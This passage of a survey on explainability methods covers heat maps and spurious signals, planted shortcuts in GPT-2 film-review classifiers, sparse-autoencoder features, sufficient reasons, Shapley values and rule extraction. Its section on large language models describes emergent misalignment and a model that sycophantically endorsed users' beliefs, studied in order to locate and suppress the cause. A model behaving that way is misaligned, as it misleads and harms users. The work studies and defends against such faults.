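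They planted three signals (a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each signal was paired with one class. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that lacked the signal and that the network had put in another class, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the signal's class. If 180 out of 200 switch, the score is 0.9. They called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. Step 4 of the procedure can use the same calculation, which doesn't need a heat map.

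The next table gives their results for networks that estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, with the tag as the signal. All figures are structural similarities.

| Method | Tag present, faulty network: map compared with the tag alone | Tag present, sound network: map compared with the tag alone | No tag: faulty network's map compared with the sound network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
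| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

In the first column, all four methods highlight the tag in images given to the faulty network. The values in the second column are not much lower, so the methods also highlight a tag that the network doesn't use. For the plain gradient, the difference is only 0.09. Clark and colleagues found the same kind of false alarm with watermarks. A bright patch over a tag is weak evidence that a network uses the tag until someone has compared the map with one from a sound network.

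The last column is harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that the methods do not reveal a tag the user doesn't know about, but by their own rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did differ for three of the methods. An engineer with only the faulty network would have no second map for comparison, and even with both maps she would see a difference that does not look like a tag. With the blurred background, all four methods did badly even when the blur was in the picture.

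The 2022 study also covered two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines, usually with example pictures. When the researchers tested specifically for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected the first two but not the blur, and it gave fewer false alarms than heat maps. When they tested only medical concepts, the results for faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly. Influence functions estimate which training images affected a prediction most. They returned more training images with the signal for faulty networks than for sound ones, provided that the input also contained the signal.

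Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, then rated models' suitability for deployment from 1 to 5. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other.

| Shown alongside the predictions | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
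| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Among those who saw only predictions, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 with or without the warning. Without the warning, heat maps and TCAV scores lowered the median by a point, to 3. Adebayo and colleagues found this drop statistically significant, but a median of 3 still would not have kept the model out of a hospital.

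A more recent test of an image network shows why the choice of input matters. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted an artificial patch in the training images for a two-class task, then applied Grad-CAM to a test image the network had misclassified. The heat map gave no hint of the patch, because the test image did not contain one. The researchers argue that finding such a fault requires methods that trace a prediction back to particular training images and to regions within them.

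### Practitioners with an interactive tool

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, report better results from giving people several kinds of explanation at once. They built a tool around a network that recognises ten species of bird, and planted faults in the network by choosing its training pictures. For instance, every gila woodpecker in the training data appeared with a cactus. The tool had a table of which species the network confused, heat maps, and reference notes on what each species looks like. It also had statistics in words, such as the percentage of pictures of a species in which the network used "cactus". These statistics relied on crowd workers, who named whatever the heat maps highlighted.

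Eighteen practitioners each spent an hour with the tool. They found an average of 3.5 faults each, and some experienced participants found seven. A fault counted in full only if the participant also proposed a suitable repair. Many of the repairs were specific. For example, several people noticed that the network had learned to recognise pine grosbeaks by their red colour, which only the males have, and suggested making the yellow females a separate class.

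Word statistics showed frequent problems quickly, and five participants used them to spot suspicious features such as "cactus" and "water" without opening any pictures. Participants had to look at the pictures themselves to understand rare mistakes. For example, the network had mistaken one American goldfinch for a pine grosbeak, and participants worked out from the picture's heat map and the overall statistics that the lighting had made part of the bird look red.

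These results conflict less with those of Adebayo and colleagues than they may seem to. Many of the planted faults caused visible errors, so participants could see from the table of confused species where to start. When the network gave the right answer for a bad reason, participants usually didn't look for a fault unless the researchers prompted them, although a few came across one by chance. The published plots also leave out three experienced people who found fewer than two faults because they did not want to search in this way. Since everyone had the full tool, the study doesn't show how many faults the same people would have found from the error table and the photographs alone.

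A procedure can guard against the mistakes participants made. Some assumed that whatever the heat map highlighted in a correct prediction must be a proper feature of the bird. Some settled on an explanation after a few pictures, and one decided early that the network was biased towards colour in general and then looked only for confirmation. Only two of the eighteen asked how the tool computed the heat maps.

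### A planted shortcut in a language model

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) carried out nearly the whole procedure on a text model, from a known fault to a repair and a new test. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted the name of one of two actors into about 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, using one name only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones.

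The model classified 77 per cent of reviews correctly when they kept their original names, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the fault. Inserting the "negative" actor into positive reviews cut accuracy on them from 84 to 54 per cent, and inserting the "positive" actor into negative reviews cut it from 70 to 33 per cent. When 1 per cent of the training reviews contained a shortcut name, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor in it.

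To locate the fault, the researchers ran the model on a review with the shortcut name and again with a neutral name. They then copied the activation of one internal component at a time from the second run into the first. The output changed most when they did this for a few attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's. These heads, almost all in the late layers, detected the name and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. When the researchers reversed the experiment and copied the relevant activations into reviews with a neutral name, they reproduced 57 per cent of the shortcut's effect on positive reviews and 69 per cent on negative ones.

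The researchers also compared three attribution methods by how well their scores separated the shortcut name from random names. A new method, which traces the output of the attention heads back to words, separated them most clearly, followed by LIME and then integrated gradients. The new method needed only one run of the model per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME, but it requires access to the model's internals. The test was easier than an auditor's task would be, because the researchers already knew that the fault concerned names.

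Switching off the heads responsible reduced the average accuracy loss caused by a misleading name from 30 percentage points to 6, and changed accuracy on unaltered reviews by less than one point. But the repair worked unevenly. The "negative" actor's name now lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points, while the "positive" actor's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3. Anyone who repeated the test with only one name could have concluded that the fault was gone or that the repair had failed, depending on the name.

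Attributions can also guide a search for shortcuts that nobody planted. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses them to choose which words to alter. In metamorphic testing, a tester changes an input in a way that should not change the right answer, and counts a different output as a failure. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, but must be confident that the change doesn't affect it. The failures in the study included recurring patterns such as over-reliance on topical keywords and on named entities, which is the same kind of fault as relying on the actors' names in the film reviews.

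### Features inside large language models

Some faults in a language model are not tied to any particular word in the input. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained further on bad answers in a narrow field, such as health, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers have looked for the cause in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, using a sparse autoencoder. This second network re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often name what a feature responds to.

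OpenAI first compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training, much as step 3 recommends, and looked mainly at features whose activity had risen. It found one that it describes as a "misaligned persona". OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activity had fallen most, and reports that several relate to a helpful assistant and have a causal link to good behaviour.

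A feature can change a great deal without causing the bad answers, however, and a sound version of the model isn't always available. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore apply attribution to the internal features of a single model. They sample a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and estimate how much each feature contributed to each answer. For a feature with direction *d*, the estimate at one token (a word or part of a word) is

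δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where *a* is the model's activation at that token, *ā* is its average over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the loss, which is low when the answer is probable. The second factor measures how far the feature is from its usual level, and the first how much a small change in it would affect the answer. A feature scores highly only if it is unusually active and also makes the answer more likely. The researchers average δ over the prompt, subtract the value for the good answer from the value for the bad one, and average again over many pairs. Testing two million features one by one would take far too long, so the formula uses a single gradient as a shortcut. As with image gradients, the result is a poor approximation where the model's response is flat, which the researchers acknowledge.

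The researchers tried the method on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. For each model, they tested the 100 features with the largest difference by steering, which means raising or lowering a feature while the model writes. GPT-5 graded the results. Steering increased or reduced the bad behaviour for more of these features than for the 100 features whose activity differed most between the faulty model and a sound one. The same feature, associated with provocative and extreme language, ranked first in both cases. Strengthening it in sound models increased misaligned answers by 53 per cent and unwanted endorsement by 40 per cent.

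Internal features can also expose unsuspected faults in training data, which heat maps did very poorly in the 2022 experiments. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searched 10,000 examples from the training data of the language model Tulu-3 for features of the prompts that tended to occur with features of the responses. Features for mathematics, lists and the typesetting system LaTeX occurred with a feature for "hope", because many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The researchers could then test whether Tulu-3 had learned to add this sentence and what triggered it.

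A search through so many features will also produce coincidences. If 10,000 irrelevant features each have a 1 per cent chance of passing a test, about 100 will pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that the usual ways of checking features do not control for this. Using toy models whose true features are known, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that a sparse autoencoder can also mix correlated features together. This is a problem when looking for a spurious correlation, because the feature for a disease might merge with the feature for the tag that accompanies it. The method's general value is also disputed. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford University website, cites the finding that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models.

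Steering is therefore an essential part of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's method. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the reward models that score a language model's answers during training, shows what can happen without such a test. On two reward models in production use, the attributions for internal components did not predict how much those components mattered when the researchers intervened on them.

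### How a miss shows

Heat maps hardly reveal wrong labels, which may be easier to find by tracing outputs back to training examples. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) tests this on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. In a test with 20 per cent of labels flipped, the researchers labelled some animal pictures as plants, then looked for the training pictures that had influenced a generated plant. Their method retrieved both genuine plants and mislabelled animals well, but a person still has to notice that some of the "plants" are animals.

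When a method misses a fault, the explanation usually looks normal, and the sign that something is wrong has to come from elsewhere.

| Fault | What can reveal it | Sign that the explanation has missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible mark, such as a hospital tag | Heat maps of inputs with the mark, compared with a sound model's | Adding the mark changes the label, though earlier heat maps looked normal |
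| Blurred background | Blurring the background of test images | The label changes, but no region stands out in the heat map |
| Wrong training labels | Tracing outputs to training examples | The heat map outlines the right object and the label is wrong |
| Overwritten parameters | The model's error rate | Accuracy collapses while the heat maps stay the same |
| Unsuitable inputs | Comparing attributions as numbers | Wrong labels with tidy heat maps |
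| Shortcut word in a text | LIME, or tracing through attention heads | Replacing a word with a low score changes the output |
| Harmful tendency of a language model | Attribution to internal features, then steering | Suppressing the feature leaves the behaviour as it was |

Most of these signs appear only if someone changes an input or the model, or checks the labels. If a shortcut gives the right answer on all the available data, there are no errors to notice. The network that had learned sky and bamboo would have done well on any test set with the same backgrounds, and the researchers could measure its fault when they removed the animals. For a medical model, X-rays from a second hospital can expose a shortcut if that hospital's scanners and tags are different.

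## Explaining one decision by proof

A proof shows how the facts behind a decision combine, while an attribution only gives each fact a number. A system that reaches decisions by applying rules to known facts can produce a proof by recording its steps. A neural network applies no such rules, but people can still prove statements about its output. For example, they can prove that the loan model refuses everyone with an earlier default, whatever else is on the application form.

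### Traces in expert systems

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. One of them, MYCIN, advised doctors on bacterial infections and was the first to explain its conclusions with a proof trace, as Southwick recounts in *Explaining reasoning* (1991). At first it had only a debugging aid that printed the current rule in English. This was not enough, so its developers made the program record the rules it used and gave users two commands, HOW and WHY, to explore the record. These explanations began as a tool for developers, the same people for whom heat maps are usually recommended.

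Suppose the bank uses a small expert system with four rules:

1. Refuse the loan if the applicant has an earlier default.
2. Refuse the loan if debt is high and income is low.
3. Debt is high if the applicant owes more than 10,000.
4. Income is low if the applicant earns less than 20,000 a year.

An applicant with no earlier default owes 14,000 and earns 17,000. The system works backwards from the conclusion it is testing. It tries rule 1, which fails, and then rule 2, which sends it to rules 3 and 4. The proof trace is:

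```
refuse the loan (rule 2)
    debt is high (rule 3)
        owes 14,000 (application form)
    income is low (rule 4)
        earns 17,000 (applicant's answer)
```

*Knowledge-Level Explanation*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes three questions that users can ask such a system. A user asks "how" to see the derivation of an answer, and the system shows it one level at a time, moving down the trace. If the user asks how the system reached the refusal, it shows rule 2 and its two conditions. If the user asks how it derived that debt is high, it shows rule 3 and the amount.

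A user can ask "why" earlier, while the system is still collecting facts. If the system requests the applicant's income and a clerk asks why, it traces the chain of rules upward and answers that it needs the income to test rule 4, and rule 4 to test rule 2.

With "whynot", the user asks why the system failed to prove something. If the applicant earned 25,000, the bank would accept her, so there would be no proof of refusal to display. The system has to go through every rule that could have led to a refusal and show where each one failed. Rule 1 fails because there was no default, and rule 2 fails because 25,000 is not below 20,000. Southwick describes a 1977 extension of MYCIN that could answer very specific questions of this kind, such as "Why didn't you use rule 189 for Org-1?", where Org-1 is an organism.

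A trace shows which rules the system applied, but not why anyone should believe them. One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under seven, but it didn't include the reason, which is that the drug discolours young children's teeth. William Clancey found out how much of this reasoning was missing when he tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching.

Southwick distinguishes traces from two other kinds of explanation, using the example of a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead engine. The trace cites a rule linking a spluttering engine to the filter. A "strategic" explanation adds that the program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms suggested a fuel problem. A "deep" explanation is that a clogged filter prevents petrol from reaching the carburettor. A student mechanic needs the deep explanation, which requires a causal model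 of engines as well as the diagnostic rules.

This weakens the claim that logic suits people who have to reason about the subject. A proof can use a doctor's vocabulary and still leave out the medical reason. Long traces are also hard to follow, which is a separate problem. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) expect reasoning systems to be easier to understand than learned models, but don't think being symbolic is enough to make a modern system explainable.

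### Sufficient reasons

Most learned models have no written rules to trace. One can instead treat the model as a function *f* and ask which facts about an input *x* are enough to settle the output. A set of features *S* is sufficient if

for every possible input *z*: if *z_i* = *x_i* for all *i* in *S*, then *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*)

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that loses its guarantee if any fact is removed. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call this an "abductive explanation". When the output is a number, they require only that *f*(*z*) and *f*(*x*) differ by no more than a tolerance δ. In Lemeire and Buijsman's terms, a sufficient reason uses only facts about the case at hand to describe a set of inputs that all get the same output.

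For the applicant with an earlier default, high debt and a low income, the refusal has two sufficient reasons, {default} and {high debt, low income}. The set {default, high debt} also guarantees a refusal, but it is not a sufficient reason because the default alone is enough. "Smallest" means that no fact can be removed without losing the guarantee, so {high debt, low income} qualifies even though {default} has fewer members.

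### Deleting one fact at a time

A simple algorithm finds one sufficient reason:

1. Start with all the facts about the case.
2. Take one fact out.
3. Search for an input that matches the remaining facts but gets a different output.
4. If there is one, put the fact back. If there is none, leave it out.
5. Do the same for each of the other facts in turn.

Each fact needs to be tested only once. If the guarantee fails without a fact, it will still fail without that fact after others are removed from the set.

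For the refused applicant, taking the facts in the order default, debt, income gives:

| Fact taken out | Facts left | Accepted applicant who matches them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | high debt, low income | none | default stays out |
| High debt | low income | no default, low debt, low income | debt goes back |
| Low income | high debt | no default, high debt, adequate income | income goes back |

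If the default comes first, the result is {high debt, low income}. If debt or income comes first, the algorithm ends with {default}, so two of the six orders give the pair and four give the default. Both answers are correct, but an applicant who hears only about her debt and income might improve both, reapply and be refused again because of the default. A bank that reports a single sufficient reason should therefore tell the applicant whether there are others.

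A sufficient reason need not match the steps the model took to reach its output. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026), a conference talk, gives an example of a decision tree with four yes-or-no inputs. For the input (0, 0, 1, 1), the tree tests *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₄ and returns 1. The values of *x*₁ and *x*₄ alone guarantee this output, so *x*₂ is redundant. The values of *x*₃ and *x*₄ are also a sufficient reason, even though the tree never tests *x*₃ on this path. The path shows how the tree computed the output, which is useful for correcting the tree, but someone who wants to know which facts guarantee the output needs the sufficient reasons.

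### Changes that would reverse the refusal

A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of facts that, if allowed to change, could change the output. The refused applicant has two, {default, debt} and {default, income}. Removing only the default would not change the decision, because high debt and a low income still guarantee a refusal. Lowering the debt and raising the income would not change it either, because the default alone guarantees a refusal.

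The two kinds of explanation determine each other. To reverse the decision, a change has to break every sufficient reason, so it must include the fact in {default} and at least one fact from {high debt, low income}. The smallest sets that do so are the two contrastive explanations. Applying the same procedure to those two sets gives the sufficient reasons again. Létoffé and colleagues trace this relationship to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosis in the 1980s, and programs use it to list all the explanations of a decision.

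Čyras and colleagues describe a similar pairing in telecommunications. If a program cannot reconfigure a network within the given limits, it can report a set of conflicting requirements and suggest relaxing one, such as the maximum number of hops between machines.

### Two models with the same Shapley values

The applicant's Shapley values were 0.208 for the default and 0.083 each for debt and income, relative to the average of all eight possible applicants. They can't tell her whether she would get the loan without the default. To see why, suppose that a second bank calculates a score by simple addition:

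score = 0.25 + *H*/6 + *L*/6 + 5*D*/12

*D*, *H* and *L* are the same three facts as before, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. The applicant gets 1 under the rule and 1 under the score. The average over all eight applicants is 0.625 in both cases, and so are the three Shapley values the same. Yet the models treat other applicants differently:

| Applicant | First bank's rule | Second bank's score |
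|---|---|---|
| Default, high debt, low income | 1 | 1 |
| No default, high debt, low income | 1 | 0.583 |
| Default, low debt, adequate income | 1 | 0.667 |
| No default, low debt, adequate income | 0 | 0.25 |

If the second bank refuses anyone with a score above 0.6, it would have lent to the applicant had she not defaulted, but the first bank would still have refused her. The sufficient reasons distinguish the two models. The first bank's rule has two sufficient reasons for refusing her, while the only sufficient reason for a score of exactly 1 at the second bank is all three facts together, because changing any of them lowers the score.

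Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result about methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients. These methods have the completeness property and are also linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of their attributions. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, in tasks such as identifying spurious features and advising people how to get a different decision. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely, after which running the model on suitable inputs may work better than a complex attribution method. For the applicant, running the model once with the default removed is enough.

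### The dispute over Shapley values

Some researchers in logic-based explanation argue that Shapley values, as SHAP defines them, are unfit for explaining models. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values, which have no sampling error, can conflict with relevance. An irrelevant feature can get a nonzero score and rank above a relevant one, and a relevant feature can get zero, sometimes while an irrelevant one does not.

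Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no inputs, here called *a* and *b*:

| *a* | *b* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain is the first row. Whenever *a* is 1 the output is 1, so {*a*} is the only sufficient reason and *b* is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75 if neither input is known, 1 if *a* is known and 1.25 if only *b* is known. Learning *a* first therefore raises the average by 0.25, and learning it after *b* lowers it by 0.25. These changes cancel, so the Shapley value is zero for *a* and 0.25 for *b*.

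Létoffé and colleagues partly answer the objection that hardly any real model looks like this table. They give a continuous function of two real-valued inputs in which the relevant input again gets zero. This rules out the jumps in the table as the cause, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

A milder conflict occurs in the loan model when an applicant has an earlier default but low debt and an adequate income. The only sufficient reason for the refusal is {default}, so the other two facts are irrelevant. Yet their Shapley values are −0.042 each, while the default's is 0.458. These values make sense, because someone who knows the bank's model but not whether the applicant has defaulted should consider a refusal less likely after learning that her debt is low.

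One defence of Shapley values is that they measure something other than logical relevance, so the two need not agree. The critics reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) that they cannot see what a score of zero for an all-important feature could mean without misleading people. But the zero does have a meaning in the two-input example, where it is the average of a rise and an equal fall in the expected output. Sarpong and Commey also define attribution narrowly, as dividing one prediction into contributions from its features, and treat explanation as a broader category that includes rules. The critics' point about misleading people is stronger, because someone who sees a bar of length zero beside *a* will probably conclude, wrongly, that *a* doesn't matter.

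Létoffé and colleagues quote two other defenders of SHAP, Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who acknowledge that studies have found limitations in it but cite its effectiveness, its role in discoveries in science and business, and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Citations are poor evidence that the scores are right, though a discovery would be better evidence if someone had confirmed it by other means.

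The critics do not reject Shapley values altogether. *The Explanation Game* (2025) blames the function *v*(*S*) that SHAP uses, which is the average output when the features in *S* are known. The proposed replacement is

*v*(*S*) = 1 if *S* is sufficient for the output, and 0 otherwise

With this function, a feature's Shapley value is the share of orders in which learning that feature completes a guarantee of the decision. In the two-input example, *a* gets 1 and *b* gets 0. For the refused loan applicant, the default completes the guarantee in four of the six orders, and debt and income complete it in one each, so the values are 0.667 for the default and 0.167 each for debt and income.

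Those are also the ordinary Shapley values for a comparison with one person who has no default, low debt and an adequate income. The values agree because each of the three facts in the loan rule can only make a refusal more likely, so a set of facts guarantees a refusal if it leads to one even when the other facts are as favourable as possible. For a model of this kind, choosing the right baseline gives the same values as changing the function. This baseline also distinguishes the two banks, since the default's value under the second bank's score is 0.417 when compared with the same person.

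To see how much the change matters on real data, Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with their own program, nuSHAP, on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits. They measured how well the two rankings of the top five features agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to higher ranks. Mean agreement was below 0.5 on eight of the eleven datasets, including the digits, where it was zero. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, but this is too strong for some of the smaller datasets, such as one on iris flowers, where mean agreement was 0.84. The comparison also takes relevance as its standard, so it can't persuade anyone who thinks that SHAP measures something else.

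nuSHAP achieves reasonable speed by weakening the guarantee. It took 49 seconds on average for a digit, against 281 for SHAP, but for complex models it checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. Suppose the bank's sample happens to include no one with high debt, an adequate income and no default. Everyone in the sample with high debt was refused, so high debt alone would count as a sufficient reason, which is false of the model. Some compromise of this kind is hard to avoid. According to *Shapley Revisited* (2025), deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. A score that is zero only for irrelevant features would settle that question, so it must be at least as hard to compute.

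### Scores for logical formulas

Sufficient reasons show how facts combine but give no amounts. Attributions give amounts but assign them to single features. Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, combine the two by scoring logical formulas over the features. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the model's output among all the subsets of features. A subset's share is the part of the output that appears only when all its members are present and that no smaller subset accounts for.
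2. Write a formula about the features using AND and NOT, which are enough to express any logical relationship.
3. Find the subsets for which the formula is true, and add up their shares.

The loan model can illustrate the first step, with the average outputs *v*(*S*) from the Shapley calculation. The share of debt and income together is

*v*(debt, income) − *v*(debt) − *v*(income) + *v*(nothing) = 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.625 = 0.125

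For the second bank's score, the same share is zero because debt and income each add a fixed amount regardless of the other facts. This term therefore shows a difference between the two banks' scores that the Shapley values do not show.

The user also has to choose the right formula. "Debt AND income AND NOT default" is true only of the subset {debt, income}, so it scores 0.125 for the rule. "Debt AND income" is also true of the subset with all three facts, whose share is −0.125, so it scores zero. The score is zero because debt and income have no further effect once the default is known. NOT means that a fact is missing from the subset, so "NOT default" describes an applicant whose credit history is unknown, not one who has never defaulted.

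Schnake and colleagues apply the method to a model that judges whether a sentence is positive. For "That was not bad", layer-wise relevance propagation gives high scores to both "not" and "bad". The formula scores show that the two words matter as a pair, because either word without the other scores low. In one example from a model that recognises emotions in faces, the mouth without the eyes scores highest, so the model makes little use of the two together. In a simulated chemical reaction, scores for single atoms vary most for the oxygen atoms but show no clear trend. Pairs of oxygen and hydrogen atoms are important, which fits the chemistry, since a hydrogen atom moves from one oxygen atom to another.

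Users who don't know which formula to try can have a program search for the one that best matches the shares. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so the method is easiest to apply to a few words or named parts of a picture. The result is still a statistical explanation, though it is expressed in logical terms. A high score for a formula does not guarantee anything about the output. Like Shapley values, the score also depends on what replaces the missing features.

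### What a proof costs

Checking a guarantee by trying every possible input works for three yes-or-no facts. A small grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels has far too many variations. Programs therefore translate the model into logical or arithmetical constraints and use a solver, which either finds a counterexample or proves that there is none. How long this takes depends mainly on the type of model. Marques-Silva's 2026 talk gives the following picture for finding one sufficient reason:

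| Type of model | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decision trees; naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent; models in which each feature pushes the output in one direction only | Fast algorithms exist |
| Random forests, boosted trees and ordered lists of rules | Hard in the worst case but efficient in practice |
| Neural networks | Hard, with some success in practice |
| Bayesian networks, which represent probabilistic dependence as a graph | Hard, with no efficient method in practice |

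The loan rule belongs in the first row, as do some credit models that a bank might use in practice. For such models, the computation needed to find a sufficient reason does not justify giving an applicant only a bar chart.

Neural networks are harder because the deletion algorithm needs a separate proof for every pixel. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) compared VeriX, a leading deletion-based program, with a method that needs only one solver query but produces a different kind of explanation. The tests used small networks that classify handwritten digits, with pictures from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels. The one-query method scaled better to larger pictures and VeriX to deeper networks, though the deepest had only four hidden layers of 50 neurons.

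Removing many pixels at once would save time, but it can break the guarantee even when each pixel could safely be removed on its own. In the loan example, the guarantee holds if we drop either the default or the debt, but not if we drop both, because low income alone does not guarantee the decision. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by calculating an upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival label. If the limits for a group of pixels add up to too little for any rival to win, the whole group can be removed at once. Because the limits are cautious, the explanation may include unnecessary pixels, but its guarantee holds.

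The method also doesn't depend on the order of the pixels. The deletion algorithm takes longer and produces a larger explanation when the order is bad. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show. A rough heat map could supply the order without weakening the proof, because the order affects only which sufficient reason the algorithm finds.

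Boumazouza and colleagues report the first explanations of their type for a ResNet, a common design of image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Exact methods could not handle this network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) presents a faster algorithm, but an explanation still takes about an hour per image on networks with tens of millions of parameters, even when those networks have been specially trained to be easier to verify. The smallest version of GPT-2 has more than a hundred million parameters, and the method does not handle its type of architecture.

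*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a more recent approach, which works through the network layer by layer and looks for relationships among the neurons in each layer. When the researchers fixed the behaviour of some neurons, the program solved problems that it had otherwise run out of time on. They say the approach can explain deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not.

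For image networks, the guarantee is usually narrower than the definition of a sufficient reason suggests. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines sufficiency within a fixed distance ε of the original input, and *FAME* does the same. The pixels outside the explanation may vary only slightly, perhaps by 5 per cent of the brightness range. A proof could show that a patch of lung fixes the label "pneumonia" under every change up to that size. It would not rule out that the network relies on a hospital tag, because pasting a white tag onto a dark corner changes those pixels by much more than 5 per cent.

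## Extracting general rules from a trained model and reasoning with them

A sufficient reason covers one decision. An auditor who wants to know how a bank treats all its applicants needs general rules, and if the bank uses a learned model, nobody has written any down. Rule extraction derives them from the trained model, usually in five steps:

1. Choose a vocabulary, meaning the facts, concepts and relations that may appear in the rules.
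2. Query the model by running it on many inputs and recording its outputs.
3. Fit rules or a decision tree to those outputs.
4. Measure fidelity on inputs that played no part in the fitting.
5. Use the rules, for example to check the model against a policy or to predict how it will treat new cases.

Step 2 uses the model's own outputs, including its mistakes. Rules fitted to the correct answers instead would be a second model of the subject and would not explain the first.

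### Extraction by querying

Trepan, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in the 1990s, builds a decision tree from a neural network's outputs on chosen inputs. It doesn't need access to the network's internals, so it also works on other kinds of models.

Suppose an auditor can submit applications to the loan model but can't see its rule, refuse = *D* or (*H* and *L*). The tree's best first split is on whether the applicant has an earlier default, because the model refuses all four possible applicants with a default and only one of the four without. A tree that stops there refuses anyone with a default and accepts everyone else. It agrees with the model on seven of the eight possible applicants, a fidelity of 87.5 per cent.

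To decide which branch to extend, Trepan multiplies the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those cases that the tree gets wrong. The defaulters' branch scores ½ × 0 = 0, and the other scores ½ × ¼ = 0.125. Extending the second branch with questions about debt and income raises fidelity to 100 per cent.

Trepan can also make up cases. If the bank's records contain only a few applicants with high debt, a low income and no default, an ordinary tree-learning program has few such cases to learn from. Trepan generates more applicants like these and runs the network on each. As with partial dependence plots, some invented applicants may be people who could not exist.

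### Extraction from the network's parts

An auditor who can see inside the model may be able to read rules from its units. A simple unit adds up its weighted inputs and becomes active if the total reaches a threshold. This one computes the loan rule:

refuse if 2*D* + *H* + *L* ≥ 2

Extracting the rule means finding the smallest sets of facts whose weights add up to at least 2. These sets are {default} and {high debt, low income}, which give *D* or (*H* and *L*) again. The method is sound, meaning that every rule it produces holds for every possible input. But the number of sets doubles with each added input, so an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical.

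In a deep network, the rules for one layer are written in terms of the units in the layer below. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe an efficient algorithm for extracting rules from restricted Boltzmann machines, simple networks with one visible and one hidden layer. The algorithm attaches a confidence value to each rule, which helps to show when a model is given an input it wasn't trained to handle, such as a picture of a cat given to a network for handwritten digits.

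Stacking these machines into a deeper network can make the errors accumulate. If the rules for each of three layers were right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, the whole chain would be right only about 86 per cent of the time. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb take such losses as a sign that the network's knowledge is less modular than one would wish. They advise against undivided networks with millions of parameters, but many of today's large models are built that way, and querying them is usually more practical than extracting rules.

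### Rules with variables

The rules so far check the properties of one applicant. Other regularities concern relations between things, and rules for them need variables:

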